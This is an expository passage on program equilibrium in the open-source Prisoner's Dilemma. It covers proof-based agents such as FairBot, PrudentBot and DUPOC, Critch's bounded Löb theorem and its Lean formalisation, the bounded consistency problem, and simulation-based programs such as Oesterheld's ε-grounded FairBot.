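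Canning (1992) concluded in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* that players who know each other's algorithms can play rationally if one considers only a natural class of solvable games and opponents whose algorithms are rational. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible on many other sets of games and opponents, but each set needs its own algorithm, so no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

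### Is PrudentBot good enough?

Barasz and colleagues make a similar restriction informally, suggesting that PrudentBot is "good enough" for the modal agents one might expect to meet. Some of these, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, don't respond to predictions about their opponents, while others, like FairBot and PrudentBot, respond to them meaningfully. They think nobody should expect TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally.

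PrudentBot does as well as any program could against the four programs named as likely opponents. It earns 3 from CooperateBot, 1 from DefectBot, and 2 each from FairBot and PrudentBot. No program can earn more than 1 from DefectBot, or more than 2 from FairBot or PrudentBot, which are unexploitable.

The list is short, though. In the discussion of the announcement, a defender of PrudentBot said that it makes mistakes only against complicated opponents that nobody would realistically submit. But PrudentBot defects against a FairBot that uses PA+1, unless the DefectBot test uses a stronger system. That FairBot isn't complicated, and an author might choose it just for its stronger proof system.

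JustBot may also be a more likely opponent than the paper suggests. A programmer who pastes an existing FairBot's text into the proof search, instead of making the new program refer to itself, has written JustBot by mistake. PrudentBot loses little against JustBot, since it earns 2 where a program that compares texts could earn 3. WaitFairBot is a better example of an opponent one can ignore. It defects against its own copy, so a programmer who wanted cooperation would have little reason to submit it.

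A weaker standard of optimality could avoid comparing programs against every possible opponent. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out that FairBot and PrudentBot form a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by switching programs alone and they can't both gain by switching together. But this is true of any two unexploitable programs that cooperate with each other, because no outcome gives both players more than 2. Two DoubleBots also meet the standard, so it can't identify a best program.

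Another option is to compare average scores, which requires a weight for each opponent. One reader of the announcement suggested giving shorter programs more weight. This would reduce the influence of ServantOfX for a complicated X, since its code must include a description of X. It would do little to reduce the influence of TrollBot, whose code only has to include DefectBot's very short text and doesn't have to refer to itself. However, every unexploitable program scores exactly 1 against TrollBot, so TrollBot doesn't affect comparisons among them.

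Other short programs affect that comparison. PrudentBot scores higher than FairBot against CooperateBot, while FairBot scores higher against programs that test how an opponent treats CooperateBot, like the 2013 contest's sample entry. CooperateBot is shorter than any such program, so giving shorter programs more weight would favour PrudentBot. But people choose which programs to submit, and many would avoid CooperateBot because it is easy to exploit. A ranking based on length would then give the most weight to programs that seldom appear.

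## Does proof-based cooperation survive limited computation?

Unlike FairBot, DUPOC(k) could run on a computer, because it considers only proofs of up to k characters. It is unexploitable for every k, for the same reason that FairBot is. It is less obvious whether it still cooperates with other programs. DUPOC(10), for example, defects even against CooperateBot, because ten characters are too few for a proof that CooperateBot cooperates.

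### Why Löb's theorem isn't enough

Let p be the statement that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its own copy, and let □ₖp mean that p has a proof of at most k characters. DUPOC(k)'s code guarantees □ₖp → p. Löb's theorem requires the stronger premise □p → p, where □p means that p has a proof of any length. The code doesn't guarantee this, because a proof of more than k characters wouldn't make DUPOC(k) cooperate.

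Replacing □ with □ₖ throughout the theorem doesn't help, because for any fixed k the premise □ₖp → p gives no information about p. A system like PA proves it for every statement p, even a contradiction. There are only finitely many texts of up to k characters, so a long enough proof can check them all. If one of them proves p, the system proves p and therefore □ₖp → p. If none does, the check shows that □ₖp is false, which makes □ₖp → p true.

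The limit on proof length also causes a problem in Löb's proof, which uses the step □Ψ → □□Ψ to turn a proof of Ψ into a proof that Ψ is provable. The second proof has to describe and check the first, so it may be longer. Even if the first proof fits within k characters, the second may be too long for DUPOC(k) to find.

### Critch's bounded version

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016; later version in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019), Critch solved both problems by treating k as a variable. The system must then prove □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k in a single proof. Going through texts one by one can't produce such a proof, because it settles only one value of k at a time. If p(k) were a contradiction, a single proof for all k would mean that the system had proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out for any consistent system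 of this kind.

*Theorem.* Suppose the system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k. Then there is a threshold such that the system proves p(k) for every k above it.

The theorem makes four assumptions about the proof system:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k characters, as ordinary decimal or binary notation does.
- It allows abbreviations within proofs.
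- If a statement has a proof of n characters, the system can prove that such a proof exists in at most E(n) characters. For any constant c, E(c log k) must eventually be much smaller than k.

Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical proof checkers. The proof below uses E(n) = 100n to illustrate the lengths involved. Let s be the square root of k, rounded down, and let Ψ(k) be the sentence "If this sentence has a proof of at most s characters, then p(k)."

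1. ⊢ Ψ(k) ↔ (□ₛΨ(k) → p(k)), by the definition of Ψ(k).
2. Suppose Ψ(k) has a proof of at most s characters. Then □ₛΨ(k) has a proof of at most 100s characters.
3. These two proofs and line 1 combine into a proof of p(k). It takes about 101s characters, plus some multiple of log k.
4. For large k, this total is less than k. So □ₖp(k) is true, and the theorem's premise gives p(k).
5. Lines 2 to 4 establish □ₛΨ(k) → p(k) for all large k. By line 1, this is Ψ(k) itself.
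6. Lines 1 to 5 are one proof for all large k, so its length doesn't depend on k. Applying it to a particular k adds about log k characters. For large enough k, the result has fewer than s characters, so □ₛΨ(k) is true.
7. Lines 5 and 6 give p(k). ∎

If k is a trillion, for example, s is a million. The proof in line 3 then has a little over 101 million characters, far below the limit. Line 6 requires the whole argument to fit into a million characters.

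The theorem applies to DUPOC(k). Let p(k) be the statement that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of up to k characters, DUPOC(k) finds it and cooperates. The programs differ only in the value of k, so one short proof establishes □ₖp(k) → p(k) for all k. Therefore, when k is above some threshold, two copies cooperate and earn 2 each.

Critch and colleagues also extend the result to programs that randomise. Their version cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. Two copies with large k both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9 and independent choices, each copy earns 1.9 on average. A player would earn less by switching to a program that cooperates more often. A program that cooperates less often would fail the opponent's test and earn at most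 1.

### Opponents with different code and different limits

The theorem also applies if the system proves □ₙp(k) → p(k) for some n smaller than k, such as k/2, as long as n grows fast enough. This is useful when two differently written programs each cooperate after finding a proof of up to k characters that the other cooperates. A proof that both cooperate needs only a few more characters to become a proof that a particular one does. So if there is a proof of at most k/2 characters that both cooperate, and k is large, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. By the theorem, they cooperate for all large k.

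Unequal limits are harder to handle. DUPOC(n) contains the number n, so a statement about DUPOC(n) has to include n or some description of it. If n has more than a million digits and no shorter description, DUPOC(1,000,000) can't check any proof about DUPOC(n), because even the statement to be proved is too long. Both programs therefore defect.

Critch avoids this by letting the search limit grow with the length of the opponent's code. Let ℓ be the number of characters in opponent Y's code, let G be an increasing function, and let n = k + G(ℓ). A program Aₖ is *G-fair* if

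⊢ □ₙ[Y(Aₖ) = C] → Aₖ(Y) = C.

A G-fair program cooperates whenever a proof of up to k + G(ℓ) characters shows that its opponent cooperates with it. Critch proves that any two G-fair programs cooperate once both their limits are large enough, provided G grows fast enough. If E(n) is proportional to n, his condition allows G(ℓ) = 7ℓ². An opponent with 1,000 characters of code then adds seven million characters to the search limit. Plain DUPOC(k) has no such allowance, so this theorem doesn't cover its games against programs with very different limits.

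G-fairness doesn't restrict how a program searches for proofs or what else it does, and the two programs can use different functions for their other decisions. CooperateBot is also G-fair, since it cooperates whether or not such a proof exists. PrudentBot isn't, because it also requires a proof about a different game.

Critch and colleagues describe this as rewarding *legible* cooperation, meaning cooperation that the opponent can verify within its search limit. For example, a CooperateBot with more than k characters of tangled code may get 0 from DUPOC(k), even though it always cooperates. Since DUPOC(k) cooperates with programs that reward legible cooperation, it gives programmers a reason to write such programs and to write them clearly.

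### Why CUPOD(k) defects against its copy

CUPOD(k) is the mirror image of DUPOC(k), which protects itself from the sucker's payoff. CUPOD(k) never exploits its opponent, because it defects only if it has found a proof that the opponent defects, in which case the opponent does defect.

Two copies of CUPOD(k) nevertheless defect against each other when k is large. Let p(k) now be the statement that CUPOD(k) *defects* against its copy. If p(k) has a proof of up to k characters, CUPOD(k) finds it and defects. So □ₖp(k) → p(k), and the bounded theorem gives p(k) for all large k. The argument is the same as for DUPOC(k), with cooperation and defection swapped.

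For very small k, the searches fail, and each program makes its default move. Additional computation therefore has opposite effects on the two programs.

| Match | Very small k | Large k |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC(k) and its copy | D, D | C, C |
| CUPOD(k) and its copy | C, C | D, D |
| CUPOD(k) and DefectBot | C, D | D, D |

A longer proof search raises each program's payoff from 1 to 2 when two DUPOCs play each other, but lowers it from 2 to 1 when two CUPODs do. Against DefectBot, a longer search raises CUPOD(k)'s payoff from 0 to 1. A defector can still escape detection by making its code so complicated that proving it defects would take more than k characters.

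Critch and colleagues draw an analogy to human institutions. Two organisations may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they then open their records to each other, a prediction that both will defect can become self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues suggest that, before opening their records, such organisations adopt a policy more like DUPOC's, cooperating once they can verify that the other will. The theorem itself concerns programs that search for formal proofs, so it gives no evidence about how often organisations behave this way.

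### What happens when DUPOC(k) meets CUPOD(k)?

When FairBot plays CUPOD with unlimited proof searches, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjectured the same outcome for DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) but couldn't prove it, because the bounded theorem doesn't apply. DUPOC(k) cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, while CUPOD(k) defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, so finding a proof of a statement about this match doesn't make that statement true in the same way.

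Critch and colleagues considered it invalid to argue from symmetry that DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k) while CUPOD(k) cooperates. The argument is that exchanging C and D in DUPOC(k)'s code gives CUPOD(k), so the two programs should make opposite moves, and DUPOC(k) must be the one that defects because no opponent can exploit it. But the proof checker is part of both programs, and exchanging C and D in the rest of the code leaves the checker unchanged. Suppose the proof system writes C as 0 and D as 10. A proof about cooperation with exactly k characters might then have a counterpart about defection with k + 5 characters. One program would find its proof, while the other would stop searching before it reached its own.

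Duclaux and colleagues make the argument valid by building a proof system in which the two moves are interchangeable. Their system is PA with two extra symbols, one for each move. An added axiom makes one symbol stand for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. Proof length is the number of symbols, each counted equally. The proof then has four steps.

1. *Exchanging the moves in a proof.* Take any proof and swap the symbols for C and D throughout. The logical rules don't depend on which symbol appears, the axioms of PA mention neither, and the added axiom has a swapped version that is also an axiom. The result is therefore a valid proof of the swapped statement, with the same length.
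2. *Exchanging the moves in a program.* Swapping C and D everywhere in DUPOC(k), including in the statement it tries to prove, gives CUPOD(k). The same swap turns CUPOD(k) into DUPOC(k).
3. *Comparing the searches.* The statement that CUPOD(k) tries to prove about DUPOC(k) is the swapped version of the one that DUPOC(k) tries to prove about CUPOD(k). By step 1, either both statements have a proof of up to k symbols or neither does. If both do, DUPOC(k) cooperates and CUPOD(k) defects. If neither does, DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates.
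4. *Excluding one outcome.* DUPOC(k) never cooperates with a defector, because the proof system is sound. So neither search succeeds, and DUPOC(k) defects while CUPOD(k) cooperates. ∎

Step 3 requires that swapping the two move symbols turn a statement about DUPOC(k) into one about CUPOD(k). A statement of arithmetic refers to a program by a number, and swapping symbols doesn't change a number, so the statement would still be about DUPOC(k). Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program and its swapped version the same base number. Each program's name combines this number with the two move symbols, and the order of the symbols determines which program the name refers to. Swapping them turns the name of DUPOC(k) into the name of CUPOD(k).

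When DUPOC(k) plays CUPOD(k), DUPOC(k) defects and gets 3, while CUPOD(k) cooperates and gets 0. This holds for every k. DUPOC(k) looks for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates, and CUPOD(k) looks for a proof that DUPOC(k) defects. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof of k symbols or fewer.

However, the proof covers only this symmetric system. In another system, soundness rules out DUPOC(k) cooperating while CUPOD(k) defects, but it doesn't rule out mutual cooperation or mutual defection. For instance, both would cooperate if DUPOC(k) could find a short proof that CUPOD(k)'s search fails. The original conjecture concerned proof systems in general, so it remains open for systems that treat the two moves differently.

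### A correction: DIMCID always defects

DIMCID(k) stands for "defect if my cooperation implies defection". It searches for a proof of up to k characters that, if it cooperates, its opponent defects. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Critch and colleagues presented it as a way to prevent exploitation and stated, as an easy example, that DIMCID(k) cooperates with CooperateBot. The implication "if DIMCID(k) cooperates, CooperateBot defects" seems plainly false, so there should be no proof of it.

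Duclaux and colleagues show that DIMCID(k) defects against every program once k is large enough. Let p be the statement that DIMCID(k) defects against a given opponent. A proof of p shows that DIMCID(k) doesn't cooperate, so the implication it searches for has a false premise and is true. A few more characters turn the proof of p into a proof of that implication, and DIMCID(k) defects when it finds one. So if p has a short enough proof, p is true. The bounded theorem then gives p, whatever the opponent does.

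Without a limit on proof length, the level method gives the same answer. If p means that DIMCID defects, and the opponent always cooperates, DIMCID's implication reduces to p, so its rule becomes p ↔ □p. This is also the equation for FairBot against its own copy, where p means cooperation. Its only solution is ⊤, so DIMCID defects.

CIMCIC avoids this problem because a proof that it defects would make it cooperate, whereas a proof that DIMCID defects makes it defect. The result also settles another open problem from 2022: DUPOC(k) and DIMCID(k) both defect for large k, since DIMCID(k) always defects and DUPOC(k) can't prove that DIMCID(k) cooperates.

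### The check in Lean

A proof about programs that search for proofs about each other is easy to get wrong, as the DIMCID example shows, so Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean. Their formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. They designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code over about two months.

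Lean's kernel checks every proof, so readers have to trust the kernel, Lean's three standard axioms and an existing library of mathematical logic called Foundation, but not the agents. Readers also have to check that ten definitions describe the intended game, because the kernel can confirm only that a theorem follows from them. These definitions specify, among other things, the proof system, the length of a proof and the move that a program makes.

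About 96,000 of the lines concern Critch's fourth assumption, about E(n). Earlier work had assumed that the number of characters needed to prove that a proof exists grows only in proportion to the length of that proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their system, a polynomial of degree 16. This is still enough for the bounded Löb theorem, because the argument applies the bound only to proofs much shorter than k. The theorem and DUPOC(k)'s cooperation with its copy therefore hold for this system without an unproved assumption about efficiency.

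The formalisation also determines the outcomes of most matches between twelve programs. These outcomes are the basis for studying competing populations and programs with only partial information about each other. Of the 78 pairs, counting each program with its copy, Lean confirms a definite outcome for 69 when k is large. The outcomes of the other nine depend on an open question about proving that a search has failed.

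### How long is a proof that a search has failed?

When DUPOC(k) finds a proof, the proof itself shows that the search succeeded. But a proof that the search failed has to rule out every text of up to k characters, and Duclaux and colleagues give a program for which k characters aren't enough to do this.

```
# AntiBot(k), given the source code of Y
if a proof of up to k characters shows "AntiBot(AntiBot) = D":
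    return C
else: return D
```

Suppose AntiBot plays its own copy. If there were a proof of up to k characters that it defects, it would cooperate, making the proved statement false. A sound proof system can't prove a false statement, so no such proof exists, and AntiBot defects. This means any proof that it defects, including one that first shows that its search fails, must be longer than k characters. So for at least some programs, a proof of the move they make after a failed search must be longer than the search limit.

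Limited computation matters when one program must prove that another program's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program called CupodTrollBot(k) that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CUPOD(k), and otherwise cooperates. When it plays DUPOC(k), no such proof exists, so it cooperates. But DUPOC(k) cooperates only if it can prove this within k characters, which requires a proof that CupodTrollBot(k)'s search fails. Nobody knows whether that proof fits. If it does, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DUPOC(k) defects and gets a payoff of 3.

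The question is closely related to an older one about consistency. Let Con(n) be the statement that no contradiction has a proof of n or fewer characters. Suppose a short proof shows that a search through all proofs of up to k characters finds no proof of some statement X. A contradiction implies every statement, so adding a few characters to a proof of a contradiction would turn it into a proof of X. The short proof that the search fails therefore leads to a short proof of Con(n) for some n just below k.

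A consistent system like PA can prove Con(n) for each particular n, since there are only finitely many texts to check, but by Gödel's theorem it can't prove Con(n) for all n at once. The length of the shortest proof for a given n is an open question. Checking every text separately takes exponentially many steps in n, but *Provability of Consistency*, a post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, describes a method by the logician Pavel Pudlák that gives PA proofs of length polynomial in n. *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent* (Urquhart, 2018) cites Pudlák's lower bound of about n/(log n)² characters.

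These bounds leave a wide gap. If n is a million, the lower bound is only a few thousand characters, ignoring constant factors, while a polynomial upper bound such as n² would be a trillion. For these programs, the question is whether about n characters are enough, and n lies between the two bounds. Duclaux and colleagues call this the *bounded consistency problem* and know of no answer. For their main results, they assume that the proofs of failure don't fit, then repeat the analysis on the opposite assumption. They present the first assumption as a convention and don't claim that it is more likely to be correct.

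### PrudentBot with a limit

The problem affects PrudentBot because its second test requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. When the opponent is DUPOC(k), PrudentBot must prove that DUPOC(k)'s search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates will fail.

Duclaux and colleagues show that a limited PrudentBot exists by defining one, PrudentBot(k), which uses the same proof system and the same limit k for both tests. It is unexploitable because its first test is the same as DUPOC(k)'s. Its other outcomes depend on whether proofs of failure fit within k. The table shows the outcomes for large k, with PrudentBot(k)'s move first.

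| Opponent of PrudentBot(k) | Proofs of failure don't fit | Proofs of failure fit |
|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot(k) | D, D | C, C |
| DUPOC(k) | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCIC(k) | D, D | C, C |
| CUPOD(k) | D, C | D, D |
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |

If the proofs don't fit within the limit, PrudentBot(k) defects against every program in the library, including its own copy. The unlimited version that uses PA for both tests does the same. PrudentBot(k) would then be unexploitable but have little advantage over DefectBot. If the proofs do fit, it cooperates with its copy, DUPOC(k) and CIMCIC(k), as intended.

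A longer search for the second test would probably restore this cooperation whichever answer is correct. Let PrudentBot(k, K) use limit k for the first test and K for the second. Pudlák's method gives a polynomial-length proof of Con(n), which can be extended with a few more steps to prove that DUPOC(k)'s search fails against DefectBot. So if K is a large enough polynomial in k, DUPOC(k) passes the second test. A copy of PrudentBot(k, K) also passes, because it defects against DefectBot as soon as its first test fails, and so the proof only needs to cover that first search, which has limit k.

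Even when the second test is passed, the bounded Löb theorem gives mutual cooperation only if the proof system can also show, in one proof for all k, that the longer search succeeds. This seems likely, because Pudlák's proofs follow the same pattern for every n. If so, only the first test remains, and the argument is the same as for two DUPOCs. PrudentBot(k, K) would still defect against CooperateBot, which fails the second test at any limit.

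However, a fixed K works only against opponents with moderate limits. Urquhart cites a lower bound implying that a proof that DUPOC(m)'s search fails takes at least about m/(log m)² characters. If this is more than K, DUPOC(m) fails the second test, and both programs defect. Raising K allows cooperation with more opponents, but never with all of them. The unlimited PrudentBot had a similar problem, since for every PA+n there was a harmless program that failed its DefectBot test.

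A program could also keep the limit at k and use a stronger proof system for the second test, as Barasz and colleagues did. The framework of Duclaux and colleagues doesn't allow this, because all its programs search in the same system. Outside that framework, a program could run its second search in that system plus the axiom that the system is consistent. The axiom covers all values of n at once, so a proof that DUPOC(k)'s search fails would need only a fixed number of characters plus about log k. That proof would fit within k characters for all large k, whatever the answer to the bounded consistency problem. That problem therefore matters most for programs that have to judge each other with a single proof system and a single limit.

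### The cost of searching

All of these results concern what the programs would do if they had enough time to finish. The sample code by Critch and colleagues searches for proofs by going through every text in alphabetical order, using an alphabet of 100 characters. There are about 10¹⁰⁰ texts of up to 50 characters, far too many for any computer to check, and a useful proof is unlikely to fit in 50 characters. Critch and colleagues estimate only that a full proof that DefectBot defects should take less than a billion characters.

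A further problem is that the theorems prove the thresholds exist but don't give their size. The Lean formalisation uses a degree 16 polynomial. Ignoring constants, the bounded Löb argument then needs (log k)¹⁶ to be smaller than k, which, except for very small k, is true only above around 10³². The true threshold could be much lower, because the proof needed only some polynomial bound and there was no reason to find the best one. Critch and colleagues list as an open problem how to calculate the proof length that each match actually requires.

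The programs don't have to search in alphabetical order, though. The theorems depend on which proofs exist within the limit, and the order affects only the running time. If DUPOC(k) tried the proof of its own cooperation first, two copies would finish in a fraction of a second. But the exact proof depends on the opponent's code, so a program that tries only a few prepared proofs recognises few opponents. This is again close to comparing texts. Proof assistants have more flexible methods that look for promising steps towards a given statement, and Critch and colleagues conjecture that with these methods two DUPOCs could cooperate on an ordinary computer. They leave open how much the two programs' code could differ before the search became too slow.

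Oesterheld argued in 2019 that a program needs less computation to run its opponent than to search for proofs about it. Critch and colleagues reply that a well-directed proof search can need even less, because a single proof can replace a long chain of programs running each other.

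## Can a program simply run its opponent instead of proving things about it?

Running the opponent is a more direct way to find out what it will do than proving things about it. The obvious program, called CopyBot here, has only one instruction.

```
# CopyBot, given the source code of Y
return Y(CopyBot)
```

CopyBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. Oesterheld told Filan that a program like this would be enough if the players submitted their programs one after the other. A second player who has read CopyBot's code knows that it will match any move, so cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns only 1.

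But if both players submit CopyBot, neither program outputs a move. The first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever. Two FairBots avoid this problem because each looks for a proof that the other cooperates, and Löb's theorem guarantees that there is one.

### The ε-grounded FairBot

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses randomness to end the loop. Its program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise does what CopyBot does.

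```
# ε-grounded FairBot, given the source code of Y
with probability ε: return C
otherwise: return Y(ε-grounded FairBot)
```

The post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* contains a five-line Python version of this program. Suppose both players submit it with ε set to 0.05. Each call draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates immediately if the number is below ε. One run might go as follows.

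1. Player 1's program draws 0.62, so it runs player 2's program.
2. The simulated copy of player 2's program draws 0.31, so it runs player 1's program.
3. The simulated copy of player 1's program draws 0.03 and returns C.
4. The copy in step 2 receives this C and returns C. Player 1's program then does the same.

Player 2's actual program makes its own draws, so its chain of simulations may be much longer or shorter. That chain also ends in C, because the code returns D only if the opponent did so first.

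Each call has a probability ε of being the last, so the chain ends with probability 1. The expected number of calls, N, satisfies N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, so N = 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, each player's program makes 20 calls on average, counting the first. About one chain in 170 has more than 100 calls.

The two programs don't have to use the same ε. Oesterheld notes that one value can even be 0, which makes that program CopyBot. The other program's random draws are enough to end the chain of simulations.

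### What the random cooperation costs

Against DefectBot, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε and gets 0 when it does. DefectBot earns 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε on average, and the ε-grounded FairBot earns 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, these averages are 1.1 and 0.95.

To see when two copies are in equilibrium, suppose one player switches to a program Y that cooperates with probability q. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player always earns 1, plus 2 if the opponent cooperates, minus 1 if the player cooperates. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so Y earns on average

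1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is below 1/2, Y's expected payoff increases with q and reaches its maximum of 2 when Y always cooperates. If ε is above 1/2, DefectBot earns more than 2. So the pair is an equilibrium if and only if ε is at most 1/2. In Oesterheld's note, which uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the limit on ε is 2/3. Y can't do better by cooperating only in simulations, because it receives the same source code whether or not the game is real.

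The program can be in equilibrium with its copy without being strictly unexploitable, like the version of CliqueBot that occasionally cooperates unconditionally. A player who switches to DefectBot gains one unit with probability ε but loses one unit otherwise.

Opponents that randomise can get the payoff of 3 more often than DefectBot does. Suppose Y chooses its move with a fair coin and ε is 0.05. The coin toss in the simulation is separate from the one in the real game, so the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates while Y defects in about 26% of games. The reverse happens in about 24%, so the losses nearly cancel out. In general, if Y cooperates with probability q, its average payoff exceeds the ε-grounded FairBot's by 3ε(1 − q), which is largest for DefectBot, where q is 0.

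A smaller ε makes the program safer and slower.

| ε | Average number of calls against a copy | DefectBot's average payoff | Program's average payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

Filan objected that much of this work is wasted, since the two programs call each other repeatedly and the answer is always C. A proof of cooperation doesn't get longer when ε gets smaller. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a compiler could recognise the pattern, sample the length of the chain directly and skip the calls. For two ε-grounded FairBots, it could return C without running anything. The compiler would then be doing a limited kind of proof, although it would need to recognise only a few patterns.

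Simulation has an advantage over proof when the opponent's code is hard to analyse. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network. It may be impossible to prove anything about the network's output, but a program can still run it. Similarly, if a CooperateBot's code is so tangled that DUPOC(k) can't find a short enough proof that it cooperates, DUPOC(k) defects. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with the same bot as long as its code eventually returns C.

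### Simulations as earlier rounds

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round, each call further out corresponds to a later round, and the actual game is the last round.

The payoffs correspond too. Consider a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that has a 5% chance of ending after each round, and so lasts 20 rounds on average. Against an opponent that always defects, tit for tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, averaging 19 in total. The defector gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, averaging 22 in total. Dividing by 20 gives 0.95 and 1.1, the same averages as in the program game.

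Oesterheld extends this method to other two-player games and other strategies. A player chooses a strategy, π, which consists of a first move and a rule for responding to the opponent's last move. The resulting program, an ε-grounded πBot, follows π within its simulations. In a game with several degrees of cooperation, the rule could be to respond a little more cooperatively than the opponent's last move. The program inherits properties of the strategy, including how much an opponent can gain by exploiting it.

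However, the strategy can use only the opponent's last move. This excludes grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection and so needs the whole history. It also excludes win-stay, lose-switch, which repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected. This strategy depends on both players' last moves, and simulating both would require two calls. Programs that make two calls may never stop, as the three-player case below shows.

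### Cooperating with CooperateBot

Like FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot when it could earn 3 by defecting. Filan called this "pretty sad", but Oesterheld described a situation in which defecting would be a mistake. The example uses the ladder of programs that starts with CooperateBot, in which each higher program copies the move its opponent makes against the program one level below.

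Suppose a player picks a program from this ladder at random, taking CooperateBot with probability ε and otherwise going up one level and drawing again. An opponent's move against CooperateBot now also determines how the level 1 program treats that opponent. With ε = 0.05, a program that defects only against CooperateBot gains one unit in 5% of games but loses two units to the level 1 program in 4.75% of games, so it averages 1.955 instead of 2.

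Whether this matters depends on who wrote the opponent. Oesterheld thought that a CooperateBot from someone who knows the research on program games would be suspicious. He guessed that perhaps 30% of the programs in an ordinary tournament do nothing useful, and that an entrant should mostly try to exploit them.

A program that relies on simulation has difficulty telling whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. It could run the opponent against DefectBot, but the opponent would then receive DefectBot's text and might respond to that. Oesterheld mentioned a setting in which programs can run each other but can't read each other's code. There, a program could test this by running its opponent and answering every call the opponent makes with D.

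### Why three players are harder

With three players, a natural extension is to cooperate with probability ε and otherwise simulate both opponents. Cooper and colleagues show that this usually fails, because the simulations multiply faster than they end. With ε = 0.05, each call leads to an average of 1.9 further calls, so there are on average 3.6 simulations at the second level and more than 600 at the tenth.

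Let h be the probability that a call halts. It halts if it cooperates immediately or if both of its simulations halt, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε), and for ε below 1/2, h is the smaller one. With ε = 0.05, the program outputs a move only about 5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that such programs can fail to halt whenever each makes more than one direct simulation on average.

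The same thing can happen with two players. Suppose a cautious author writes a program that runs its opponent twice and cooperates only if it gets C both times. When it plays the ε-grounded FairBot, each simulation of the cautious program starts two simulations of the ε-grounded FairBot, which again start an average of 1.9 simulations of the cautious program. The match usually never finishes, even though both authors wanted to cooperate.

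In some three-player games, one simulation is enough. Cooper and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives one unit to every player, including itself, and each defector keeps two units instead. Each program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates one randomly chosen opponent and copies its move. If one player always defects, each of the others defects with probability p, where

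p = (1 − ε)/2 + (1 − ε)p/2.

The first term covers simulating the defector, and the second covers simulating the third player, who also defects with probability p. This gives p = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε). Defecting gains one unit but loses 2p because the other two players cooperate less, so it brings no net gain if ε is at most 1/3.

This works because everyone responds to a defection in the same way, no matter who started it. In another of their examples, player 1 can punish only by moving three units from player 2 to player 3, or from player 3 to player 2. If player 1 simulates player 2 and gets a defection, player 2 may have started it or may only be punishing player 3. A single simulation can't distinguish these cases, so player 1 can't determine whom to punish, and the original program can't sustain cooperation.

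### Using the same random numbers

Cooper and colleagues (AAAI 2025) keep the simulations from running forever by coordinating the programs' random draws. Each program receives a long list of random numbers as input, so it can choose which numbers to give the programs it simulates.

The program counts how many numbers in the list come before the first one below ε. That count is the number of earlier rounds, which the program then simulates in order. For example, if ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.44, 0.03, the program simulates three earlier rounds.

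1. For round 1, it runs every program, including itself, on the list starting at 0.03. Each one finds a number below ε at once and makes its opening move.
2. For round 2, it runs every program on the list starting at 0.44. Each one simulates round 1 and responds to it.
3. For round 3, it runs every program on the list starting at 0.31.
4. It chooses its actual move, in round 4, on the basis of all three earlier rounds.

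All the simulations stop at the same number, 0.03, so they can't continue forever. The programs now have the whole history, so they can use strategies such as grim trigger.

The method would still be extremely slow if the programs repeated every calculation. With three players and 19 earlier rounds (the average number when ε is 0.05), a single program would make 4¹⁹ calls, or about 275 billion. Almost all of them would be duplicates, since there are only 57 different simulations, one for each of the three programs in each of the 19 rounds. If the program stores and reuses each result, the expected running time grows only as a polynomial in 1/ε, provided the strategies themselves are quick to calculate.

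Cooper and colleagues first assume that all players receive the same public list of random numbers. They prove a folk theorem almost as broad as Tennenholtz's. For any outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold that player to, there is a simulation-based program equilibrium with the same average payoffs, even if the outcome requires the players to coordinate their random choices. Unlike Tennenholtz's programs, which had to match character for character, these respond only to moves and to whether a program has used private random numbers.

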